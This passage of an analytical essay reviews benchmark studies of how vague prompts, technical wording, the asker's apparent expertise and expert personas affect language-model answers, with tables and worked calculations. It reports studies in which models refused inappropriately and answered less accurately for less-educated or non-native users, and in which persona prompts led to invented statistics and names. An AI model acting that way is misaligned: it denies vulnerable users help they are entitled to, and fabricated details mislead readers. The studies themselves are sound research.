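- An XpertBench task asks whether a contract is valid when a company buys another firm's unpaid invoices without being qualified to do so. The answer must not declare the contract invalid for that reason alone, without deeper analysis.

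The memo needs a fact that is easy to overlook. The bank's answer could list both kinds of loan and still be inadequate, because it needs to give their order. The contract question has a familiar answer that the expert considers too simple.

A judge model checks each criterion, and the score for an answer is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $x_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. ProfBench and XpertBench use only positive weights. PRBench also has negative ones, so an expert can deduct points for discussing a tax rule that doesn't apply to the case.

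Suppose a rubric has three desirable points with weights of 10, 7 and 7, and a weight of −6 for an irrelevant rule. An answer that makes the first two points scores 17/24, or 0.71. If it adds the irrelevant rule, it scores 11/24, or 0.46. With negative weights, a model can therefore score higher by choosing among the familiar points than by listing them all.

### How much of the problem is missing facts

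Wang and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the test of supplying the fact. ProfBench tasks normally come with documents that the professionals found relevant. The researchers also ran the tasks on OpenAI's o3 without these documents, first without web search and then with it.

| Score for o3 | No documents | Web search | Documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria about extracting or recalling information | 43.3% | 51.1% | 60.4% |
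| Criteria about reasoning | 54.8% | 57.9% | 61.8% |
| Overall | 52.0% | 56.1% | 61.4% |

Supplying the documents raised the information score by 17 points and the reasoning score by 7. Even with them, o3 missed about 39% of the available credit, compared with 48% without them.

Part of that gain came from making vague prompts complete again rather than from adding specialist knowledge. Removing the documents had left some prompts without figures they needed, such as a property company's income for the quarter, and models often replied by asking for them.

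Search helped o3 much more in some fields than in others. In finance, o3 scored 17.5 points lower without the documents, and search recovered 12.4 of those points. In physics, the documents themselves added only 6.2 points, and search recovered 1.0.

Repeated attempts provide further evidence that missing facts weren't the whole problem. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer each task 16 times with the documents supplied. On one chemistry task, its scores ranged from 11.2% to 63.8%. A model without the necessary facts could hardly have reached 63.8%, so in its worst attempts it probably failed to bring up or apply facts it had.

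Answer length wasn't the main obstacle either, since a setting that made GPT-5's answers about a third longer raised its score by only 1.1 points.

Larger models did better on both kinds of criteria. GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 scored 46.6%, 56.7% and 64.4% on information, and 48.3%, 60.1% and 66.2% on reasoning. Reasoning scores rose about as much as information scores, which suggests that larger models don't just store more facts. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest had a more uneven effect, adding nearly 14 points in chemistry and none in physics.

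On PRBench, web search raised o3's score on the hard legal questions from 35.2% to 39.8% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the hard finance questions from 26.6% to 20.7%. Akyürek and colleagues found that the models that lost points relied too heavily on outside sources and didn't give a cohesive answer. They had chosen questions that a model could answer by reasoning alone, so search had less to add than on ProfBench. These figures come from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

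*Xpertbench* calls the same problem "retrieval interference": continued searching brings in material that distracts the model from its analysis. The paper does not report how often this happens, but the explanation is plausible because each search adds facts, and the model needs judgement to choose among them.

### The criteria that models miss most

On ProfBench, the best model, GPT-5, scored similarly on criteria for information (64.4%), reasoning (66.2%) and style (65.3%). Its scores varied far more by field, with 80.0% in consulting and 49.3% in physics. Weaker models were more likely to miss information. The open model gpt-oss-120b, for example, scored 48.7% on information and 55.5% on reasoning.

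On PRBench, models did relatively well at following instructions and giving practical advice. They did worse at accuracy and at "process transparency", Akyürek and colleagues' term for showing the formulas, steps and sources so that another professional can check the work. Scale Labs' *prbench legal* also lists handling uncertainty as a weakness. The criteria for handling uncertainty give credit for stating assumptions, asking for missing details or covering several scenarios.

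Average scores can also hide gaps in particular specialist fields. On a group of criteria about corporate and international tax law, GPT-5 scored 64% and Grok 4 scored 16%.

*Xpertbench* doesn't break its scores down by kind of criterion. The hardest field was engineering and applied sciences, where no model reached 50%, while GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% in finance. The paper describes answers in which an early mistake about a basic principle spoils all the reasoning that follows, but doesn't report how many there were.

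A model can miss a criterion without lacking the relevant knowledge. One criterion for the ProfBench vaccine memo requires stating that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments. Any recent model could produce that statement if asked, but might leave it out as irrelevant to a memo about bonds.

An XpertBench genetics task has the same problem on a larger scale. It consists of three questions about DNA samples, and its rubric has 30 criteria. To meet one of them, an answer must explain how a mutation disables a particular enzyme, although none of the questions require this. A model could answer all three questions correctly and still lose many points. A prompt that omits such requirements is somewhat incomplete, so scores on these benchmarks reflect some vagueness in the prompts as well as a lack of expertise.

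(The rubrics may also contain mistakes. For a task about a dialogue between Confucius and Socrates, the paper prints criteria for a lesson on reading digital clocks, though this could be a slip in the appendix.)

### What newer models score

In roughly a year, the best PRBench scores rose by about 9 points in finance and 11 in law. Meta makes the leading model, Muse Spark 1.3, and bought nearly half of Scale AI in 2025. The benchmark's questions are also public, so any developer could train on them. An independent test of the leading models would therefore be valuable.

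Newer models don't always score higher. On the legal questions, Scale Labs lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 49.0%, the same as GPT-5, which is more than a year older. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.8%, although it ran at a higher reasoning setting. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 43.1%.

Another legal benchmark ranks the models very differently. *DAYJOB*, from Surge AI, which sells training data, has agents carry out longer assignments, including contract reviews and research memos. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 41.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 26.5%. The rankings may differ because PRBench checks a single reply for 10 to 30 separate points, which could penalise a terse model. A high score on one of these tests is poor evidence that a model is good at law in general.

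How a benchmark reports its results can also make models look better or worse. In Surge AI's tax benchmark, an attempt passes only if it earns at least 95% of the rubric's points. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts. If a rubric had 20 equally weighted criteria and a model met each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it would miss at most one, and so pass, in only about 10% of attempts. A pass rate of 10.8% could therefore come from answers that meet most of the criteria.

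None of the three rubric benchmarks reports a score for professionals, so it's unclear how well an expert would do. XpertBench's experts wrote a reference answer for each task, but the paper gives no scores for those answers. An expert's score could be well below 100%, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model is 60% as good as an expert. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* compared financial models that different analysts had built for the same company. When one analyst's model served as the answer key for another's, the median score was 0.33 out of 1. Those analysts had to estimate a company's future, which leaves more room for disagreement than many PRBench questions do.

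The same study allowed for such disagreement by checking the mechanical parts of a valuation exactly and comparing the parts that need judgement with the range found in professional practice. The agents were far better at building a financial model than at working out the company-specific assumptions that determine its result, and this gap remained even after fine-tuning.

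## Technical wording and the apparent expertise of the asker

A pharmacist asking on behalf of the knee patient would write "losartan with hydrochlorothiazide" where the patient might write "a blood pressure tablet". The pharmacist would probably get a better answer, for two possible reasons. The drug names narrow the question by revealing that the patient takes a RAS inhibitor and a diuretic. They also suggest that the asker knows some medicine, which may lead the model to write a more advanced reply.

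Some technical wording suggests that the asker is an expert without much changing the question. "Is a topical NSAID first-line for knee osteoarthritis?" and "Should I start with an anti-inflammatory gel for the wear and tear in my knee?" ask almost the same thing. A model could reasonably discuss clinical trials in reply to the first and explain how to rub in the gel in reply to the second, but it should recommend the gel in both.

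A technical term can change the sum over possible intentions by making a particular case or a particular kind of asker more probable. Most studies change several things at once, but an experiment can separate these effects by changing only the vocabulary while keeping every fact, or by changing only the description of the asker while keeping the question.

### Replacing words with more specific ones

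Schreiter (2024), in *Prompt Engineering*, a master's thesis, tested whether more specific vocabulary helps models answer questions in science, law and medicine. The scores for specificity come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns and verbs in trees, with broad terms at the top and narrow ones below. "Poodle", for example, sits below "dog". The thesis gives the score of a noun or verb as

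$$S = d + \log\frac{1+n}{N} - \log l$$

Here $d$ is the word's distance from the top of the tree, $n$ is the number of narrower terms beneath it, $N$ is the size of the whole tree, and $l$ is the number of meanings the word has. A word therefore scores higher if it is further down the tree and has fewer meanings. The middle term looks wrong, because it gives a higher score to words like "animal" that have many narrower terms beneath them. The plus sign may be a misprint for a minus.

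Schreiter used multiple-choice questions from MMLU (school to professional level) and GPQA (postgraduate science), and arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. For each noun, a program gathered broader and narrower alternatives and picked the least specific, the most specific and one in between. It then replaced 33%, 67% or 100% of the replaceable nouns, which produced nine new versions of each question. It did the same with verbs. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large 2, Granite 13B and Flan-T5-XL, all from 2024 or earlier.

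More specific nouns made little difference. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and test showed a statistically significant correlation between noun specificity and accuracy, and it was negative. For verbs, four of the 12 correlations were significant, all negative. The clearest harm was on the arithmetic problems, where three of the four models had correlations between −0.78 and −0.89. Each correlation rests on only ten points, one for the original wording and nine for the altered versions.

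These results don't show that specialist wording is useless or harmful, because many of the replacements made no sense. One law question was about which legal theory would best decide a case involving a dog breeder. After the program replaced every noun with its most specific alternative, the question was which "legal atomism" would "decide this humiliation". Mistral Large 2 also lost the most accuracy (0.154) when *broader* words replaced all the nouns, which suggests that garbled text caused much of the loss. Verbs may matter more in arithmetic because they often determine the calculation, so changing "gives" to "lends" may change the answer.

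Schreiter also reports a best range of specificity, from about 17.7 to 19.7 for nouns and 8.1 to 10.6 for verbs. These ranges come from the scores at which each model gave the most correct answers, not the highest share of correct answers. If a model got 50 of 100 questions right at a score of 18 and 15 of 20 right at a score of 22, this method would choose 18, although the model was right 50% of the time there and 75% of the time at 22.

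The supposed best score also changed with the words in the prompts. For Granite 13B, it was 17.2 when broad words replaced a third of the nouns and 22.0 when narrow words replaced all of them. The ranges probably reflect which words were common in the questions, so they aren't a useful target for people writing prompts.

### Removing detail is a different test

*DETAIL Matters* (Kim, 2025) found a much larger effect from varying the prompt's level of detail. GPT-4 wrote 30 reasoning tasks, six in each of five categories, and rewrote each at two lower levels of detail. The average length fell from 124 tokens to 57. GPT-4 and o3-mini, both now old, answered all three versions, and GPT-3.5 checked their answers against a key.

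With no special instructions, GPT-4 answered 60% of the vague versions correctly, 70% of the moderate ones and 83% of the detailed ones. The figures for o3-mini were 34%, 51% and 68%. Taking the most common answer from five attempts raised GPT-4's score on the vague versions to 75%, still below its score for single answers to the detailed ones. The benefit of detail depended heavily on the kind of task:

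| Kind of task | Vague | Moderate | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | 45% | 69% | 92% |
| Logic puzzles | 50% | 66% | 86% |
| Understanding code | 48% | 62% | 77% |
| Common sense | 71% | 75% | 79% |
| Making decisions | 52% | 55% | 54% |

Kim told GPT-4 to keep the core question but "remove guidance and constraints". In a mathematical problem, a constraint may be a number the answer depends on. The answer key stayed the same, so a model could lose points for failing to guess a missing condition. This would explain why the gains were largest in mathematics and logic. The decision tasks may have gained so little because they had no single right answer.

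The study therefore measures how much worse answers get when prompts are vague, and it provides little evidence about technical wording. It is also very small, since a single task makes up about 17% of its category. Nobody checked the tasks or answers by hand. Kim advises using the differences only to judge the direction of an effect.

To confirm that the three versions differed in specificity, Kim measured their perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text with $n$ fragments $x_1, \dots, x_n$, perplexity is

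$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions of the next fragment were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely fragments. The average perplexity was 18.9 for the vague versions, 30.3 for the moderate ones and 45.7 for the detailed ones.

Perplexity is a doubtful measure of specificity because a text can be surprising without being informative. If a model gives the three fragments of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. Replacing the last fragment with a rarer word that has a probability of 1/512 raises the perplexity to 16. The rare word might be a drug name that makes the question specific, or it might be a spelling mistake. The bare phrase "legal atomism" would probably score high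 too, while the complete question "What is the capital of France?" would probably score low.

The score also depends on the model used to measure it. Kim gives the example of GPT-2-medium, an early model that might assign a drug name a far lower probability than a current model would. Kim acknowledges that perplexity is only a heuristic and suggests looking for measures with a better theoretical basis.

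The two studies are compatible, because Kim removed information that the answer depended on, whereas Schreiter changed words and tried to keep the meaning. A technical term should help when it carries information that the answer depends on, and deep research agents scored lower when Wen and colleagues made such terms vaguer.

### When patients describe the case themselves

Comparing patients' real questions with exam questions can't show whether wording matters, because the two also differ in other ways. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that patients tend to write short, open-ended questions in everyday words and leave out important context. Medical exam questions are long and technical, and include everything needed to reach a single right answer.

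*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. A language model rewrote clinical cases in patients' own voices, and further checks tested whether the rewritten cases kept the facts. Clinical language models then answered multiple-choice questions about the cases. They were less accurate on the versions in the patient's voice, and if the checks worked, missing information can't explain the drop.

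Vocabulary may explain only part of the lost accuracy, since a patient's account can also differ from a doctor's in length, order and tone. The study tested several remedies, including telling the model to ignore how the patient described the symptoms and having it rewrite the account before answering. If rewriting restored the lost accuracy, the model must already have had the knowledge and had trouble only with the way the case was told.

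### Telling the model who is asking

The other way to separate the two effects is to keep the question the same and change the asker. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested three leading models of the time on questions about factual knowledge and common misconceptions, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The models were less accurate, less truthful and more likely to refuse inappropriately when users had less education, had weaker English or came from outside the United States.

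This is more troubling than a change of tone, because the right answer to a factual question doesn't depend on who is asking. The models are old, so the result may not hold for current ones. But it shows that information about the asker has changed the accuracy of answers as well as their reading level.

Users can also be more satisfied with replies that fit their expertise. In *ExPerT* (2026), 16 participants rated their satisfaction with different replies to questions they had asked earlier. Replies based on the participants' own statements of their expertise received an average rating of 4.01, and those based on a program's estimate from their questions and typing received 3.98. Both scored significantly higher than replies written without information about expertise. However, a novice may be satisfied with a clear answer that is wrong.

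### Matching levels in real conversations

The best-known evidence that sophisticated prompts get sophisticated replies comes from Anthropic. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a million conversations with the company's model Claude from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated how many years of education a person would need to understand the user's prompts and, separately, the replies. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.925 when averaged by country, across 117 countries, and 0.928 when averaged by American state.

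Appel and colleagues conclude that Claude can give highly sophisticated responses but tends to do so only when the prompt is sophisticated. They also suggest that how people write prompts determines how effective the model can be. The correlation is much too weak a basis for that second claim.

The topic of a conversation affects both measures. Requests about software averaged 13.8 years of education for both prompts and replies, while requests about managing everyday life averaged 9.1 for prompts and 9.4 for replies. Suppose these were the only two topics and every conversation matched its topic's averages. A country where 80% of conversations were about software would average 12.9 years for both prompts and replies, and one where 20% were would average 10.0 for prompts and 10.3 for replies. Every other mix would fall on the same straight line, so the correlation across countries would be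 exactly 1, even though no user's choice of words had affected any reply.

Claude also rated both the prompts and the replies, so an advanced reply could have made it rate the prompt as more advanced. The ratings have some outside support, since prompts for an occupation's tasks scored higher when more of its workers had degrees. But Appel and colleagues warn that none of their measures is exact.

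A strong link between national averages also doesn't mean that a person who switches to technical language will get a more advanced reply. In the same report, Claude succeeded less often in countries with more sophisticated prompts. It succeeded more often in American states with more sophisticated prompts, but that pattern disappeared when the researchers allowed for other differences.

A more advanced reply may not be better. The number of years of education needed to read an answer measures its difficulty, and a wrong answer can be very difficult. Claude succeeded, by its own assessment, at 66% of college-level tasks and 70% of those requiring less than a high school education. The college-level rate is probably lower because those tasks are harder. Most of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's summary of the report, and newer models have since replaced it.

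An earlier study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot found much less matching. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo rate the expertise shown by each side in 25,033 conversations from June 2024. It rated 63.9% of users as novices, but Copilot's replies as proficient or expert in 77% of conversations. A model can evidently write at a high level for people who appear to know little. However, this scale measures expertise rather than years of education, and an expert who types a short question can look like a novice.

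Estimated satisfaction was lower when Copilot's replies showed less expertise than the user had. The link was moderate for complex tasks (a correlation of −0.29) and almost absent for simple ones (−0.04). Users at every level of expertise wrote more when the reply was close to their own level. Palta and colleagues note that these results are all correlations, so they can't show that more expert replies would have made users more satisfied.

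Experience with a model may also matter. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was about 3 points when people were compared only within the same kind of task, and about 4 after adding controls for the model, country and type of use.

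These users also wrote prompts that required more education to read, but their wording may not explain their success. They may have learned to include the necessary facts, or to notice a bad answer and ask again. Anthropic also points out that early users may have been more skilled from the start, and that people who got poor results may have left. Here too, Claude judged which conversations were successful.

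### Telling a model to act as an expert

Many users start a prompt with a line such as "You are an experienced cardiologist". This assigns expertise to the model and doesn't directly describe the asker, but it can also raise the level of the reply. It adds no facts about the case. *Principled Personas* (2025) proposes as a minimum standard that a model given a relevant expert role should do at least as well as it does without one. It also argues that a model should ideally show its competence without being told to act as an expert.

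Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that open models answered factual questions less accurately when told to act as experts. Accuracy on the MMLU benchmark fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short role description and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model correctly calculated the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but miscounted the outcomes when told to act as a mathematics expert.

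The roles did improve some written answers. On a test that a judge model scored out of 10, long role descriptions raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and technology, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. Hu and colleagues argue that roles improve format and tone, which models learn in later training, but interfere with recalling facts from pretraining. This explanation fits the results only loosely, since science answers also need facts.

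In models trained to reason step by step, even unrelated roles improved scores on reasoning, coding and science. Some of the benefit of an expert role may therefore come from adding text to the prompt.

Open-ended questions show the trade-off more clearly. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 questions to GPT-4o mini without a role, with a general expert role, and with a detailed role that a program had matched to the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers out of 5:

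| | No role | General expert | Matched role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |

The matched roles made answers deeper and harder to read without making them more accurate. They slightly raised the overall score for requests for advice, from 4.38 to 4.40, but lowered it for requests to explain a concept, from 4.44 to 4.32. Someone who wants to understand how interest rates affect inflation may be better off with an answer that avoids economists' terms. The answers with matched roles were also longer, and a judge model may rate an answer as deeper because it is longer.

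A test of newer models checked for that problem. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took real requests in which users had assigned a role, and removed the role from a copy of each one. Eight models then answered both versions in simulated conversations of three to five turns. The table gives the change that the role made for five of the models, in percentage points of each scale:

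| Model | Expert depth | Correctness | Obeying explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −17.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −28.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +0.5 | −30.1 |

The average gain in depth remained after Ji and colleagues allowed for length, and also when they used judge models from three other companies. Three people who scored a sample of the answers largely agreed with the main judge about depth. The correctness results are much less reliable, because the average effect switched between positive and negative depending on the judge. The main judge, Qwen3.5-397B, also graded its own answers.

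The drop in instruction following is the most reliable result, since a program checked requirements such as word limits and banned words. The drop is surprisingly large for such a small change to the prompt. Compliance fell most on rules about the answer's content and less on rules about its format. A user who needs an answer to meet strict requirements has a good reason to leave the role out.

Roles also led to more unsupported details, mostly because they made answers longer. Of 321 such details classified from Qwen3.5-397B's answers in expert roles, about a third were statistics and a quarter were names of people, organisations or other entities. These details make an answer sound more expert, and a reader without specialist knowledge would struggle to spot the invented ones.

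A role can still draw out knowledge that a model's answer would otherwise omit. In one example, the prompt was for a way to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the answer described a generic prediction program. With the words "as a data scientist" added, it also included a warning that the large amounts of fluid normally given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. This is a single example that the researchers picked, but it shows that the model could produce the warning even though its first answer left it out. A pharmacist's role might similarly lead a model to mention kidney risks to the knee patient.

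## Specialist tasks set by vague prompts

Many requests for specialist help leave out details the model needs, since people who could write the complete prompt would often need less help. The model then has to supply the expertise and also guess the facts of the case. Telling it to answer as a pharmacist, for example, doesn't tell it which blood pressure tablet a patient takes.

### What researchers left out of their own questions

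Wen and colleagues studied this problem in deep research agents with a test they call UNDERSPEC-DR. To find out what real users leave out, they first had three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, spend two weeks asking an agent called DR Tulu questions from their own work. The agent couldn't hold a conversation, so a researcher who was unhappy with a report had to rewrite the question and resubmit it until the answer was satisfactory.

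This produced 203 pairs of first and final queries. In 176 of them, the final query contained information that the first one lacked. In 45% of those 176 pairs, the first query was missing a limit on its scope, such as a time period, place or population. In 37% it was missing a precise technical term, and in 33% it was missing a preference about the answer, such as what to compare or how to present it. About a fifth of the pairs had more than one of these gaps.

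These percentages describe failed queries by three people. The researchers shared a conversation only when the first report disappointed them, so the figures don't show how often specialists' questions are vague. The researchers may also have learned some of the terms in their final queries by reading the agent's first report.

### Making complete queries vague

To measure the effect of each kind of gap, Wen and colleagues took complete queries from the benchmarks ResearchQA, ScholarQA-Bench and DeepResearch Bench. GPT-5.4 mini wrote separate versions of each query that removed its scope, replaced its technical terms with everyday words, or removed its preferences, wherever the query contained them. It also wrote a version that combined all the applicable changes. This gave 477 queries without scope, 409 without technical terms, 150 without preferences and 886 with the changes combined.

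To check whether the rewritten queries resembled real ones, the researchers put the final queries from the 176 pairs through the same procedure, then showed GPT-4o each result beside the query the person had first typed. GPT-4o picked out the machine-written one 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, barely better than guessing. Two members of the team then each read half of the benchmark variants and corrected the 6% that sounded unnatural and the 8% in which the technical terms weren't properly hidden.

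GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one or a person might have told the queries apart better. The version with everything removed also leaves out more than most real queries do. Only about a fifth of the researchers' first attempts had more than one gap, whereas this version came from instructing the rewriting model to "remove all the important details".

Three agents answered the queries, with up to 15 searches or other tool calls each. DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR are fairly small models trained for deep research, and GPT-5.4 is a general model that had the same tools as DR Tulu. The judge model scored every answer against the needs in the complete query. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

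| Benchmark | Agent | Complete | No preferences | No scope | Blurred terms | Everything removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 79.1 | 69.4 | 61.5 | 56.5 | 29.4 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 | 61.0 | 49.6 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 21.5 |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi-DR | 84.0 | 76.3 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 33.4 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 47.7 | 50.4 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 30.8 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 48.9 | 49.6 | 37.7 |
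| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi-DR | 43.8 | 41.4 | 35.7 | 39.5 | 20.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 45.7 | 44.1 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 25.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 | 39.1 | 38.7 | 35.9 | 32.5 | 21.4 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi-DR | 43.1 | 42.3 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 25.9 |

Removing everything lowered the agents' scores by 28% to 65%. Removing only the scope, or blurring only the terms, caused a statistically significant drop in seven of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark, and removing preferences did so in four.

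Wen and colleagues therefore advise users to concentrate on scope and terminology. That is sensible advice, but the evidence that preferences matter less is weaker than it looks. Only 27 of the ResearchQA queries stated any preferences. DR Tulu's average without them was 9.7 points below its average for complete queries, which was not a significant drop, while a gap of 1.6 points on DeepResearch Bench was significant. A test on 27 queries can easily miss a real effect. (The columns also average over different queries, because many queries had no preferences or scope to remove. This may be why DR Tulu seems to do better on ScholarQA-Bench without preferences.)

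### How much of the loss an agent could have avoided

One complete query was about the advantages and risks of giving tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, as an inhaled mist to patients who bleed after tonsil removal. DR Tulu scored 83 out of 100 on it. When the query didn't mention tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood or bleed into the lungs, and scored 42. That was a reasonable way to read the shorter query, which contained no sign that it was about tonsils.

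Some of the loss was therefore unavoidable. Let $S_c$ be an agent's average score on complete queries and $S_v$ its average on the vague versions. Let $S^*$ be the best average that any agent could achieve by answering the vague versions straight away. Then

$$S_c - S_v = (S_c - S^*) + (S^* - S_v)$$

The first bracket is the loss from the missing information, and only the second is the agent's failure. The experiment measures their sum.

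Much of the lost score could be unavoidable. Another query was about how temperature affects the nets that the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* uses as traps. DR Tulu's score fell from 75 to 25 when "a fungus" replaced the name. Suppose the asker was equally likely to mean any of five species, and a report scores 75 if it covers the right one and 25 if it covers another. A report on one species would then average 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 25 = 35. Unless covering several species at once scored higher, the agent could not recover 40 of the 50 lost points.

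Leaving out other details didn't lower the agent's score because its default was right. One question was about methotrexate for "moderate-to-severe" eczema. DR Tulu discussed severe cases even when the query didn't mention severity, and scored 100 on both versions. When another query said "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent" instead of sodium hydroxide and zeolite, the agent still discussed both substances, and its score rose from 59 to 84. Both examples are single answers that the researchers picked, so the rise may be due to chance.

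The scoring also seems to penalise an agent for asking a question. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification instead of answering in 18.1% of the ResearchQA queries with everything removed, which was arguably the best thing it could have done. But a reply that only asks a question can hardly meet a rubric written for a full report. If those replies scored zero and would otherwise have earned 61.0, GPT-5.4's score on the complete versions, they would account for about 11 of the 39.5 points it lost.

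Wen and colleagues also conclude that agents with stronger research abilities lose more when queries are vague. Three agents are too few to establish this pattern, and these three don't follow it consistently. On ResearchQA, Tongyi-DR had the highest score on complete queries and lost the most points, but an agent with a higher score can lose more points, and Tongyi-DR lost the smallest share of its score. On ScholarQA-Bench, GPT-5.4 had the highest score and lost 14.7 points, while Tongyi-DR had the lowest and lost 23.1.

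### Well-cited reports on the wrong subject

The vague queries had little effect on how well the agents' citations supported their claims. With everything removed from the query, the share of cited documents that supported the claim they were cited for went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. No kind of gap changed this share significantly. Wen and colleagues conclude that vagueness doesn't lead to more hallucination.

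That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no effect. GPT-5.4's drop of 2.1 points could be chance or a small real decline. The measure also doesn't cover claims without citations, and it leaves out ResearchQA and Tongyi-DR. Even when the query was complete, about half of the documents DR Tulu cited didn't support its claims.

A report can answer the wrong question and still have citations as good as usual. For example, a report on tranexamic acid might cover bleeding lungs when the question was about bleeding tonsils. Someone who checked its sources might find nothing wrong with them. A doctor would notice the mistake at once, but a user who didn't know that the type of bleeding matters might not.

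### What the agents searched for

Wen and colleagues studied how agents filled the gaps by tracing the words in each search to where they first appeared: the user's query, an earlier search or a retrieved document. Words that appeared in none of these probably came from the model's training. When the query lacked its scope, or every type of detail the study removed, agents generally took fewer search words from the query and more from the model's training. Removing only the preferences made no significant difference.

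This fits the idea that a model fills gaps with its defaults, but an agent that guessed the missing detail correctly would show the same shift towards memory as one that guessed wrongly. If an agent searches for "tranexamic acid tonsillectomy", the measure counts "tonsillectomy" as the model's own word unless the user's query mentions the operation, even if the guess is right.

The agents also searched more widely when all the details were removed from the query. They jumped more often from one aspect of the topic to another, narrowed their searches less often, and found more documents they hadn't seen before. But they did not take a larger share of their new search terms from those documents, and for DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR the share fell. A person who didn't know which fungus the user meant might get search terms from a review, by noting which species make nets and then searching for each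 one.

### Why stating an assumption did not raise scores

Most answers gave no indication that anything was missing from the query. When the query had everything removed, the share of such answers ranged from 48% for DR Tulu on DeepResearch Bench to 93% for Tongyi-DR on ResearchQA. GPT-5.4 asked the user a question in 13% to 18% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and the other two agents did so in at most 2%. In the remaining cases, the agents stated an assumption and continued. GPT-5.4 mini classified the answers, and its labels closely matched the researchers' on a sample of 192.

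In three of the four kinds of vague query, answers that stated an assumption lost more points than answers that showed no awareness of a gap. This doesn't mean that stating an assumption makes an answer worse. Wen and colleagues point out that agents may overlook a gap when the likely meaning is easy to guess, and state an assumption when the query is truly unclear. In that case, the comparison would be between easy queries and hard ones.

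A stated assumption can also help the reader. If the tranexamic acid report had opened with a note that it would focus on bleeding in the lungs, a reader who wanted to know about tonsils could have stopped there and asked again. The rubric lists only the requirements in the complete query, so such a note earns no points.

### Shorter instructions for professional work

Professionals also receive vague requests, and part of their job is to work out what the client needs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could do the same. For this OpenAI benchmark, experienced professionals from 44 occupations created 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task asks for a finished product, such as a report or spreadsheet, and takes a professional about seven hours. Other experts in the occupation compare the model's product with a human one without being told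 which is which.

GDPval's normal prompts are detailed, and experts judged 89% of them well specified. For one experiment, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average by removing details such as where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders rated GPT-5's work lower with the shorter prompts, and the researchers report that the model struggled to work out the context. The experiment used an earlier version of the task set, so its results aren't comparable with GDPval's main scores.

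The removed details differ from those in UNDERSPEC-DR because a model could work out most of them, though perhaps not the preferred format. It can find the data by looking through the files. Choosing an approach takes the judgement of someone in that occupation, since the shortened prompt leaves out expert reasoning that the full prompt included. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't measure these effects separately, so GPT-5's weaker work could come from poor searching, poor judgement or a wrong guess about the format.

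Formatting may explain much of it, as it was the main reason GPT-5 lost to the human professionals even with full prompts. In another experiment, the researchers added instructions to check the work, convert each page to an image and look for faults. These instructions weren't specific to any task, but they raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points. A longer prompt can therefore help by getting a model to check its work, as well as by giving it details of the task.

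A fairly small drop in quality can wipe out the benefit of using a model. Suppose an expert lets a model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the whole job by hand if the result isn't good enough. Let $H$ be the time the job takes by hand, $R$ the time needed for the review, $M$ the time the model takes and $w$ the chance that its work is good enough. The expert saves time on average only if

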